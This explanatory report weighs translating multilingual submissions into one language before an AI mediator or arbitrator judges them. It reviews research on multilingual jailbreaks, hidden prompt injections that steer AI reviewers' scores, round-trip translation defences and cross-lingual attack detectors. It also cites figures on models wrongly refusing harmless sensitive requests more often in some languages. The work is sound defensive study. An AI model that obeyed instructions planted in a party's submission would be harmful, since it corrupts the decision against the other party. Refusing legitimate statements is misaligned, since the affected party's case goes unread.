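# Translating parties' submissions into one language before an AI model weighs them

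## How a multilingual dispute reaches an AI judge

In AI mediation or adjudication, a large language model reads what each side has written and proposes a settlement, a score or a decision. When the two sides write in different languages, the service's operator can give the model the original texts, since current models accept dozens of languages, or first use machine translation to put everything into one language, usually English. This choice affects how easily one side can manipulate the model and how much of each side's case reaches it.

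In this report, a party is a person or body with an interest in the outcome who files a statement, and a submission is that statement with its supporting documents. The translator is the machine translation system that translates the submissions into a single language, called the pivot language. The judging model is the language model that then weighs them. A person who translates is called a human translator.

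Suppose a seller in Mombasa ships tiles to a buyer in Leeds, and a third of them arrive broken. The buyer writes in English to ask for the money back. The seller writes in Swahili that the crates left the warehouse intact and that the buyer signed for them without complaint. Both have agreed to use an AI mediator that works in English.

Swahili has tens of millions of speakers, but researchers call it a low-resource language, as they do Yoruba, because little text in it is available for training models. The term doesn't describe how rich a language is. The shortage of text matters here because both the translator and the judging model learned from that text.

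### From filing to outcome

The parties file first. The seller's submission might include a two-page statement, a scanned delivery note and phone messages to the carrier, some of which switch between Swahili and English mid-sentence. Scans need text recognition before any other processing.

The next step is language identification, in which a small program labels each document or passage with its probable language. The label determines which translation route the text takes. Long statements are easy to label, but short messages and ones that mix languages are harder. A wrong label can leave a Swahili line untranslated or cause it to be processed as another language.

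The translator then puts into English anything that is in another language, and the service runs checks on the English text. Some checks are clerical, such as whether the dates, sums and names match those in the original. Others look for injected instructions, which are text in a submission that is addressed to the model and meant to steer its decision. The seller may argue as forcefully as they like that the carrier dropped the crates, because that is a claim about the tiles for the judging model to weigh, whereas an injected instruction bypasses that weighing. Parties have an obvious motive to insert such instructions, so their submissions are riskier input than most documents people give a language model.

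The judging model weighs what has passed the checks and drafts a proposal in English. The service then returns the proposal in each party's language, so the seller receives a Swahili translation. The seller also needs the buyer's statement in Swahili in order to answer it. All communication between the seller and the mediator, and between the seller and the buyer, is therefore translated, while the buyer's words reach the judging model as the buyer wrote them.

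### Three designs

Some services don't need all of these steps. Under direct reading, the judging model receives each submission in its original language, and the service translates only the decision, if anything. This preserves the seller's wording, but the service then relies on the model to understand Swahili as well as English, and on its own checks to work in Swahili too.

If the service translates everything, the judging model receives a translation of the Swahili instead of the original. This is the simplest arrangement to audit, at least for an English-speaking operator, because anyone on the staff can read the model's input. When the pivot language is English, the buyer's statement needs no translation, so "translating everything" in practice means translating one side.

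Mixed designs translate only some parts of the submissions or keep both versions. A service might translate the seller's narrative but leave contract clauses and quoted messages in Swahili, with an English gloss beside them. It might give the judging model both the original and the translation. Or it might use dual reading, in which the model judges the case once on the originals and once on the translations, and the service compares the results. These designs require more computation, and someone has to decide which version governs when the two disagree.

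### Why translate at all: canonicalization

The security argument for translating first is based on canonicalization, a long-standing software practice of converting varied inputs into one standard form so that later checks need to handle only that form.

Suppose a website reserves the username "admin" for its staff. A filter that compares names letter by letter will refuse "admin" but accept "Admin". If another part of the site ignores capital letters, whoever registered "Admin" now holds the staff name. The programmer could list every combination of capitals, but that takes 32 entries for a five-letter name and is impractical for longer ones. It is better to convert every name to lower case and then make a single comparison. For this to work, the site has to convert the name before checking it, then use the converted name everywhere else rather than the one the user typed.

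Applied to language, the idea is that a service with good English checks and poor Swahili ones should translate the Swahili into English and check it there. This appeals to designers because safety training and attack detectors have been strongest in English. The second condition also applies, and mixed designs make it harder to meet. If the detector inspects the English translation but the judging model reads the Swahili original, the model acts on text that the detector never examined.

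The analogy has a weak point, and it is easiest to see with a little notation. Write *c*(*x*) for the standard form of an input *x*. A sound canonicalization satisfies

*c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*) exactly when *x* and *y* are equivalent for the purpose at hand.

Lower-casing meets this condition for usernames on a site that ignores capitals, but translation fails it in two ways. Swahili sentences that mean the same thing may come out as different English sentences, perhaps one blunt and one polite, and sentences that mean different things may come out as the same one. For example, *vigae vilivunjika* means the tiles broke or got broken, with no suggestion that anybody did it, while *vigae vilivunjwa* implies that somebody broke them. English "the tiles were broken" can translate either, losing a distinction that matters in a dispute over who is liable.

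Besides security, the other reason for translating first is to put the parties on an equal footing. If the judging model follows English more accurately than Swahili, reading the submissions directly means it follows the buyer's English text better than the seller's Swahili one. Having both texts in English seems to remove that difference.

There are two objections, each corresponding fairly closely to one of the reasons. The first is that translation can lose meaning. A translator cannot remove only what is hostile, and a change that removes a manipulative phrase may also remove a qualification or the distinction between *vilivunjika* and *vilivunjwa*. The second is that the burden is unequal. Only the seller bears the risk of translation errors, and the seller may be unable to find them because that requires reading the English.

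The equal footing and unequal burden arguments both concern how much language handicaps the seller. The seller is handicapped by the judging model's weaker reading of Swahili if it reads the submission directly, and by translation errors if the submission is translated first. We can't work out which handicap is larger from the idea of fairness, and the answer could change with the language, the kind of document or the next release of either model.

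### How human arbitration handles languages

Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has long dealt with mixed languages, usually by naming a language for the proceedings at the start. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), a claimant includes any proposals about the language in the request for arbitration. Under the rules of the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2021), the tribunal must set the language or languages promptly after its appointment, unless the parties have agreed on them. It may also order translations of annexed documents and exhibits.

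The treatment of the original document is the more interesting point for AI systems. The legal website International Arbitration quotes a widely used set of evidence rules from the International Bar Association, under which foreign-language documents "shall be accompanied by translations marked as such". Human arbitration has therefore settled on a mixed design, as defined above. The original stays in the file with the translation, and a tribunal or an opponent can go back to it when a word becomes important.

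Lawyers already use machine translation in multilingual disputes, mostly for early, provisional work. The International Bar Association's *Technology Resources for Arbitration Practitioners* recommends it for the first stage of document review, when lawyers need the gist of many foreign-language files. In one vendor's workflow described there, the whole set gets a rough machine translation, the legal team picks out the key documents, and human translators and legal language experts then produce full versions of those. Vendors also use language identification to sort files into batches, much as in the pipeline above. An error at this stage may cause a reviewer to overlook a useful document. In an AI mediation that translates everything, however, the judging model weighs the machine translation itself as evidence.

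### The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a large not-for-profit provider of dispute resolution, and the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR) is its international division. In November 2025, the AAA opened an AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, without a hearing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It had trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The law firm Miller Canfield says in *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* that the first phase was limited to claims of up to $25,000.

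According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service now takes commercial as well as construction cases, but each case must still have only two parties and be decided on documents alone, and both parties must opt in. The association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 limit the service to monetary claims and exclude binding arbitration in California.

*AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes how the AI extracts the claims, organizes the submissions, and writes a case summary and a draft award, which a human arbitrator then reviews and signs. The parties can comment on the summaries of their case, but they do not see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association (AAA). Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, and the human arbitrator may approve,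 edit or rewrite any part of the draft.

How much protection the human step gives is debatable. The platform's conditions, the American Arbitration Association's *Digital Dispute Resolution Center™ — Additional Terms of Use* (2025), warn that AI output may be wrong, incomplete or biased, and let the arbitrator disregard it. They also forbid users to probe or circumvent the AI, which would presumably cover injected instructions, but a ban does not detect violations. Gorer raises the problem of automation bias, reviewers' tendency to accept machine recommendations even when they contain errors. This would be a greater concern with translated submissions, because an arbitrator who knows no Swahili can check the AI's account of a Swahili exhibit only against another machine's output, whereas an arbitrator who reads English can check its account of an English exhibit against the original.

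There is little experience with the system so far. The American Arbitration Association cites savings of 35 to 45% in cost and 20 to 25% in time, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The percentages must therefore rest on a short record, and they don't cover the accuracy of decisions.

The *AI Led Arbitration Rules* contain no provision on the language of submissions or on translation, and the July release notes list no translation feature. At launch, the American Arbitration Association deferred cross-border elements and cultural nuances to later phases. Its international division, the ICDR, publishes its ordinary mediation and arbitration rules in languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and notes that the English text remains official. These translations make the rules easier to read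 but give no guidance on how an AI system should treat a statement in one of those languages.

Suppose the buyer brought the tile dispute to this platform as a commercial claim. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) or the human arbitrator decides matters that the AAA's rules do not address, so one of them would have to decide whether the seller may file in Swahili, who translates and who pays. The AAA could also remove the case as unsuitable for the platform. If the case stayed, the seller would have ten business days after the buyer's submission to file a response, with one five-day extension available on request. The seller would have to understand the buyer's English and get the Swahili statement translated and checked within that time.

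A translation mistake discovered late would be hard to correct. After the arbitrator signs the award, the parties have ten business days to request corrections, and the rules limit these to clerical, typographical and calculation errors. Mistranslating *vilivunjika* as an admission that somebody broke the tiles does not clearly fall into any of those categories.

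## How far a model's safety behaviour depends on language

The security case for translating first depends on models behaving less safely in some languages than in English. That claim covers two behaviours, and the evidence supports different conclusions about each.

One safety behaviour is refusing harmful requests, such as a request for help with making a weapon. Developers teach models to do this through refusal training, and an attempt to get round that training is called a jailbreak. The other is ignoring instructions injected into a document that the model has been asked to read.

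A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still follow instructions injected into the text it reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), points out that even a perfectly safe model could do this, because the instruction may look entirely legitimate to it. An instruction to find for the seller, for example, is not harmful in the usual sense, so refusal training does little to make the judging model ignore it. The well-known findings about language concern refusals, but a party to a dispute would mostly exploit the model's tendency to follow injected instructions.

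### Refusing harmful requests

The worry about low-resource languages dates from 2023, when Yue Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. Marx and Dunaiski (2026) report in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, gave harmful answers to 83% of the Swahili requests. The usual explanation was that refusal training had been mostly in English and carried over poorly to low-resource languages. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, still give this as the general pattern, citing papers from 2024.

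Marx and Dunaiski tested seven later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with single requests translated into Swahili and three other African languages. The translated requests were mostly ineffective, and only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. The fall from 83% may overstate the improvement. According to Dan and colleagues, the 2023 work covered both plain requests and requests combined with an explicit malicious instruction. A rate as high as 83% probably comes from the combined requests, which are a stronger attack than translation alone.

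A harmful-answer rate also doesn't show why a model failed. The model may be bad at refusing in every language, the language may be hard for every model, or one particular request may work differently in that language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes. They put MultiJail's 315 requests, in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese, to models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran models at several sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. This gave 61 configurations, each a model paired with a setting. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and on a sample of 300, its safe-or-unsafe verdicts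 matched those of human evaluators 93 to 97% of the time.

The analysis uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here a configuration takes the place of the student, a harmful request takes the place of the question, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that configuration *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *l* is

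P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ) ] )

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The first inner bracket is ability and the second is difficulty. When they are equal, σ(0) gives an even chance of a safe response. The terms are as follows:

- θⱼ is the configuration's general ability to respond safely.
- δⱼₗ adjusts that ability for the language. A negative value means that this configuration is less safe in the language than it is in English.
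- βᵢ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γₗ is the difficulty that the language adds to every request, for every configuration.
- τᵢₗ is the prompt-specific gap, meaning any extra difficulty this request has in this language that the other terms don't account for.
- αᵢ is how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

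With made-up values of α = 1, θ = 2, β = 0 and δ = 0, the chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.3 and this request has a gap of 0.7, the chance falls to σ(1), or 73%. Failure rates alone would show only the 15-point change, while the equation also shows that three tenths of the extra difficulty comes from Swahili in general and the rest from this request.

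The responses alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising γ for a language has the same effect as raising τ by the same amount for every request in that language. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their gaps close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that shrinks the other gaps towards zero unless the data support them.

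The results only partly match the 2023 account. GPT configurations often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese, which fits that account. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, their safest language. The pattern is less widespread than the count of 22 suggests, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 base models and most of the 22 are Grok.

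Failure to understand the question doesn't seem to explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues classed only 2.2% of the Grok family's responses as incomprehension, and after they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than the low-resource languages. They repeated the analysis on a second dataset, XSafety, and again found 22 configurations that failed most in English, this time out of 53, though these included eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok. The reversal therefore seems real, but which models show it depends on the test, and nobody has yet explained the mechanism.

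Low-resource languages still caused other problems. Responses in them were less consistent, so a configuration might refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. An operator who tries each Swahili test case only once could easily miss this. Even after allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were much harder to handle safely than in English (leaving out the 40 reference requests), compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages.

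Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap. One reason may be that quality varied little. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations and found noticeable problems in only 11%. Bad translations did matter at the extremes, where severe mistranslations accounted for six of the 50 largest gaps, against about two expected by chance. The native speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps and attributed 12 of the gaps at least partly to culture, for instance because the request mentioned something unfamiliar to speakers of the language. All these translations were from English, so the 1% figure doesn't measure how much a Swahili statement loses when translated into English.

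### More languages and newer models

Swahili is the only African language in MultiJail, and tests in other African languages have found larger drops. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55% in four West African languages, according to *LSR* (2026). That test had just 14 requests, so a few odd translations could shift the rates considerably.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101, never refused a Yoruba request but refused a significant proportion of English ones. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points from English to Yoruba. Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harm, because a model that barely understands Yoruba may give a useless answer, which a grader then counts as harmless. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, understood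 the requests well in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and seldom complied in any of the three languages.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models can recognise a harmful request in a low-resource language and still fail to refuse it. If so, better comprehension won't automatically make them refuse. The evidence comes from tests in 23 languages on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

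The choice of model often matters more than the language. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Qwen-27B complied with fewer than 1% of translated harmful requests in each of ten languages, including Amharic, Arabic and Chinese. Llama-70B's rate was 1.2% in Dutch, 5.0% in Amharic and 12.2% in Chinese, even though Chinese has far more training text than Amharic. Apertus-70B's rate ranged from 7.9% in Arabic to 20.6% in Bulgarian, but its Amharic score is unreliable because the model got stuck repeating itself on most of the Amharic requests.

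Results are similar for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) compared Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash in seven languages and found that using a language other than English did not consistently make them more likely to help with illicit tasks. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages.

Developers publish some of their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model handled harmful requests broadly similarly in seven languages, though it was least safe in English. Its responses varied more between languages when requests were harmless but concerned sensitive subjects. It wrongly refused 1.09% of these in Arabic, 1.06% in Hindi and 0.82% in Korean, compared with 0.37% in English and 0.35% in Russian.

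Wrongful refusals matter in a dispute because a party whose statement describes an assault or a dangerous product needs the judging model to read it. On these figures, the model would be about three times as likely to refuse an Arabic speaker as an English speaker, although the risk is small for both.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, pools results from the same seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and to 99.53% in Anthropic's chat service, which has one. An AI mediator would also have a system prompt, so the prompt's wording may affect refusals more than the parties' languages do. Neither card's tests included Swahili.

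A model's safety behaviour can also depend on the language of its answer. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), requiring the model to reply in English raised the average rate of compliance with Punjabi requests about illegal activities from 68.89% to 82.22%. A judging model that reads submissions without translation often mixes languages in the same way, since it might read a statement in Swahili and draft its proposal in English.

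### Obeying instructions inside a document

Models are often most vulnerable to injected instructions in English. The experiment closest to adjudication is in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss, 2025). The researchers had a Llama 3 model review 484 papers that a major machine learning conference had accepted, giving each a score out of 10 and a recommendation. The model reviewed each paper once as written and four more times with a hidden instruction to mark it down, which was in a different language each time. The researchers machine-translated the English instruction into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic.

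| Language of the instruction | Mean change in score | Recommendation changed | Recommendation became harsher | Went from accept to strong reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 98.3% | 88.0% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 37.0% | 19.8% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all 484 papers. The attack worked almost every time in English, and in Chinese it still changed nearly every recommendation, though less drastically.

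The Arabic instruction had no apparent effect on average, but the model changed its recommendation on 37% of the papers, becoming harsher on about 20% and more lenient on 17%. The model ran at a setting meant to produce the same answer each time it got the same text, so the added Arabic is the likely cause. The instruction failed in its purpose, but a similar effect in a dispute could make a party lose essentially at random, which is hardly better than losing to a successful attack.

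Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested more languages on a simpler judgment in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. The models judged whether a passage was relevant to a query, a task search-engine researchers use them for. The table shows how often a model rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors had (the false-positive rate), with and without an injected instruction.

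| Language of the instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 22% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 54% |
| Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 51% |
| Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Thai | 22% | 43% |
| Irish | 21% | 31% |
| Swahili | 18% | 35% |

Vo and colleagues also give slightly lower baselines of 19% and 23%, so differences of a few points from the first row mean little. On GPT-OSS-20B, only the English and Russian instructions had a large effect. Qwen3-32B was vulnerable in most of the languages and did worst in Russian. Arabic instructions barely affected GPT-OSS-20B but nearly doubled the error rate of Qwen3-32B. The weak Arabic result on Llama 3 therefore doesn't hold for every model, and an operator who changes the judging model can't assume that the same pattern will hold.

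The researchers also tried a form of manipulation that contained no instruction. Its effect varied much less by language, with false-positive rates of 25 to 31% on GPT-OSS-20B and 30 to 38% on Qwen3-32B. The effect of language still depended on the model, and this interaction was statistically significant.

Filtering weakens the argument that operators must translate submissions to detect attacks. When Vo and colleagues had a language model find and remove injected text before the judging step, the false-positive rates for injected instructions fell to 19–25% on GPT-OSS-20B and 28–30% on Qwen3-32B. The filter worked in all eight languages, including Swahili, without translation into English. It was much less effective against manipulation that contained no instructions. It also sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text when there was no clear attack, which in a dispute could remove part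 of a party's case.

In an appendix to the Gemini report, Shi and colleagues describe translating English attacks into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. They had developed the attacks to make an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 leak private information. After translation, 74% were less successful, but some of the weaker attacks became stronger, most noticeably in Chinese. Shi and colleagues present this as a baseline, not a systematic study.

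Part of that result would appear even if Gemini were equally vulnerable in every language. An automated search had refined the attacks to work in English, so almost any rewording was likely to weaken the most effective ones, while the least effective had room to improve.

### Does a model obey less in a language it follows less well?

Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 ignored the Arabic instructions because its training centred on English and it follows Arabic less reliably. To obey an injected instruction, a model has to understand the text and treat it as an order, and weak knowledge of the language could interfere with either step. The relevance results fit this explanation quite well, since Irish and Swahili instructions had the smallest effects on both models, and the effect of manipulation that didn't rely on obedience varied less by language. Qwen3-32B's greater vulnerability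 in Russian than in English is harder to explain this way.

A model with poor Yoruba may fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't understand what the request is for, and may ignore an injected instruction for the same reason. It would be a mistake to count the first as danger and the second as safety, since both come from the same weakness. Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking an inability to follow instructions for security, and found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

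This protection could also hurt the seller in Mombasa, because a judging model that overlooks an instruction in Swahili may also overlook the sentence saying that the buyer signed for the crates. The protection should shrink as models get better at Swahili, and translating the submission first could remove it by turning the instruction into English. An operator also can't assume that an injected instruction will be in the same language as the rest of the submission. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that English instructions inside documents in 20 other languages often still worked on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other recent models, though success varied widely between models and methods.

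Garbled text could also explain the Arabic result. The instruction was machine-translated and then extracted from a PDF, a step that can scramble right-to-left scripts, and Theocharopoulos and colleagues report no check on either the translation or the extraction. The Gemini tests also used translations of English attacks, whereas a party who speaks Swahili could write directly in Swahili.

It is uncertain how much difference native writing makes. Marx and Dunaiski found that in longer conversations aimed at getting harmful answers, success correlated strongly with translation quality. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points in both isiXhosa and isiZulu when native speakers corrected the opening message and carried on the conversation. But the English rate also rose, by 15 points, when people carried on the conversation, so people adapting to the model's replies may account for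 much of the gain.

The age and size of the models limit how far these results generalise. The Llama 3 model was small enough to run on a laptop and was given only the first 6,000 characters of each paper. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B are mid-sized open models, and Google has since trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injected instructions. A stronger model might understand Swahili instructions better, which would make it more vulnerable, but it might also be better at recognising that it shouldn't follow them. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

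Newer work has only begun to fill the gap. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) recorded successful injections in 5 of 16 English trials, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in a mixture of Tamil and English. The mixed-language case resembles the seller's phone messages, but the researchers say the numbers are too small to compare languages. *MIPIAD* (2026) describes injected instructions in multilingual input as underexplored and validates its detector only in English and Bangla. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 56 injection attacks on AI agents, is entirely in English. None of these papers shows how a current frontier model handles an instruction written in Swahili, so an operator who wants to know would have to test the model directly.

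## What translation does to a hostile submission

If the operator translates submissions before the model judges them, the translator also processes any injected instruction. Suppose the seller in Mombasa adds an instruction in Swahili for the judging model to refuse the refund. The translator may omit the instruction or garble it so badly that the English is no longer an instruction. Or it may translate the instruction accurately, and the judging model then reads it in English instead of Swahili.

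An instruction that survives may become stronger, because the judging model may obey English more readily, as Llama 3 did in the academic reviewing experiment. But translation may also expose the instruction to a detector that works best in English and would have missed the Swahili. The same instruction can be both easier to obey and easier to catch, so the net effect depends on how large each change is. (A translator that is itself a language model may also obey the instruction or refuse to translate it, which is a separate problem.)

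### Characters and meaning

Language models process text as tokens, which are short runs of characters, and some attacks depend on an exact sequence of tokens. The sequence can look like gibberish to a person and still push the model towards a particular response. Gibberish has no meaning for a translator to carry over, so the English version usually lacks the sequence. But a translator may copy it unchanged, as they would a reference number.

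Attacks that mix scripts to get past a filter tend to fail for a similar reason, since the translation comes out in ordinary English spelling. The comparison with "Admin" and "admin" fits this case best. But translation only removes the disguise. Any readable instruction underneath is now in plain English, and something still has to detect it.

A plainly worded injected instruction works through its meaning, not its specific characters, so a good translator preserves the attack. Better translators should therefore preserve more injected instructions, just as they preserve more of the honest text around them.

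Little is known about how many hostile instructions get lost in translation. *MIPIAD*, which presents the English and Bangla detector, used machine translation to produce its Bangla attacks and warns that these may preserve instructions less faithfully than attacks written by people in Bangla. It doesn't estimate how much is lost.

### Round-trip translation

An early defence used translation to disrupt attacks that were already in English. Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, machine-translated jailbreak prompts through three languages outside English's language family, then back into English. On Vicuna, an open model of the time, this cut the attacks' success rate from 98% to 26%, compared with 52% when they used only one language. The three-language version also stopped more than 70% of attacks that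 relied on gibberish.

The prompts in the main test were fluent English, so lost characters can't explain that result. They came back from translation 6 to 7% shorter, with almost 20% fewer words that weren't on a list of 3,000 common ones. Yung and colleagues think the simpler wording made the harmful purpose, which survived translation, more obvious, so the model refused as it was trained to.

That explanation makes the result a poor guide to disputes. Refusal training does little against an instruction to find for the seller, so translating that instruction into plainer English might only make it easier to follow. The experiment also used attacks written without translation in mind, whereas a party who knows that the service translates everything can plan for it. Even for harmful requests, the effect varies. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found on small models that repeated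 translation made such requests more successful in some languages, and that the effect of changing the script depended on the script.

Round-trip translation did considerable damage to harmless input. Yung and colleagues gave 500 school maths word problems to GPT-4, which solved 435 of the originals but only 357 after translation, 18% fewer. They describe the impact as low, but it looks high for a dispute, because a claim for a third of a shipment of tiles is much like a school maths problem, where changing a few words changes the sum. A single translation from Swahili into English should do less damage than four in a row, but the experiment doesn't show how much less.

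### Detecting attacks after translation

The most thorough test of translating before detection concerns toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 pipelines in 17 languages, using five translation systems and nine classifiers. Some pipelines classified the original text, while others translated it into English first. All the test material was natural text, mostly from social media and online comments, which human annotators had labelled as toxic or not.

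The measure for most comparisons was AUC, the probability that a pipeline scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

How well translation did depended on what data the untranslated classifiers had trained on. Some had trained on data that didn't match the test, for example because it came from a different kind of website. The best translation pipeline beat the best of these in 13 of 16 languages. When a classifier had trained on matching data in the same language, translation won in only 3 of 7. An operator handling Swahili trade disputes is unlikely to have matching training data, so 13 of 16 is the more relevant figure. That figure could be inflated because there were more translation pipelines to choose the best from, but translation still won in 12 of 16 languages when both approaches used the same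 classifier.

Bell and colleagues used the same English classifier and the same multilingual classifier throughout, and found that translating helped more when the language had more web text and when the translator was better. Languages with little web text, which most need help, therefore benefited least.

The pattern reversed when the detector was a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It was more accurate on translations than on originals in six of the seven low-resource languages, presumably because it handled those languages so badly that even a mediocre translation helped. An ordinary English classifier run on the translations also beat the language model in six of the seven. None of the 17 languages was Swahili, and the datasets differed between languages, so the results are better evidence of general trends than of what would happen in any one language.

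Toxicity detection is only an approximation of injection detection. A toxic comment usually contains something offensive, while an injected instruction can be polite and use the same vocabulary as the rest of a submission. It is recognizable because it is addressed to the model and specifies what to decide. Translation may preserve that feature better than it preserves insults, since many slurs have no direct equivalent in another language, so detection after translation could work better for injections than for toxicity. But these results don't provide a detection rate for injections.

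In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a complete detector on the same plan. It identifies the language of a text and translates anything that isn't in English. A safety model then writes a short assessment and labels the text safe or unsafe. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models had been trained on too little harmful text to translate it well, so they retrained theirs on a million examples of such text in 132 languages.

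X-Guard labelled 97.2% of texts correctly in English but only 70.4% across all 132 languages. The test used the same 500 texts translated into each language, and the same safety model labelled them all, so the loss must come from earlier steps. These include both the machine translation that produced the test texts and X-Guard's own translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific failures of their translator.

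Compared with Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger detector that reads the original text, X-Guard was more accurate in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai but less accurate in French, Italian and Spanish. In Hindi it scored 85.0% against 72.8%, and in French 70.4% against 87.2%. Good French translation is widely available, so X-Guard's poor result there probably reflects its own small translator. An operator would therefore have to test the translator it uses.

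X-Guard's clearest advantage was on attacks that mix languages within a message, where it was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama Guard. It detects the mixing and translates each part separately. The test had only 100 prompts, but it's relevant to the seller's phone messages, which also mix languages.

### Detecting attacks without translation

A detector that works across languages would remove much of the reason to translate. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MLJailDe, a jailbreak detector that uses translation only during development. The researchers translated English jailbreaks and harmless prompts into ten languages, including Swahili, and discarded translations that had changed meaning or stopped working. They then trained a small model to place jailbreaks close together in its internal representation, whatever their language, and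 harmless prompts further away.

Trained on English alone, the detector caught only 10.6% of jailbreaks in a test covering English and the ten other languages. With the multilingual training data, it caught 97.3%, with almost no false alarms. It also worked on languages missing from its training. A version trained without Swahili caught 29 of the 30 Swahili jailbreaks. However, the samples are small, and every language used translations of the same 60 English prompts. The headline F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, is 98.5%, but that is the best of five runs, and the average F1 was 97.3%.

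General-purpose models needed no special training to find most of the attacks. GPT-5 caught 99.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of them, while Prompt Guard, a small detector built for jailbreaks and injections, caught 53%. However, Jiang and colleagues' precision figures imply that GPT-5 also flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts, and Claude about 17%. A false flag could delay a harmless statement or lead to part of it being removed.

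Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tried a method with no training at all. They used an embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. The system stores the embeddings of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and compares each new text *x* with all of them:

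*s*(*x*) = max *f*(*x*) · **c**, taken over every stored prompt **c**

Here *f*(*x*) is the embedding of the new text, and the product measures how similar the two are. If the closest match scores above a threshold, the system blocks the text.

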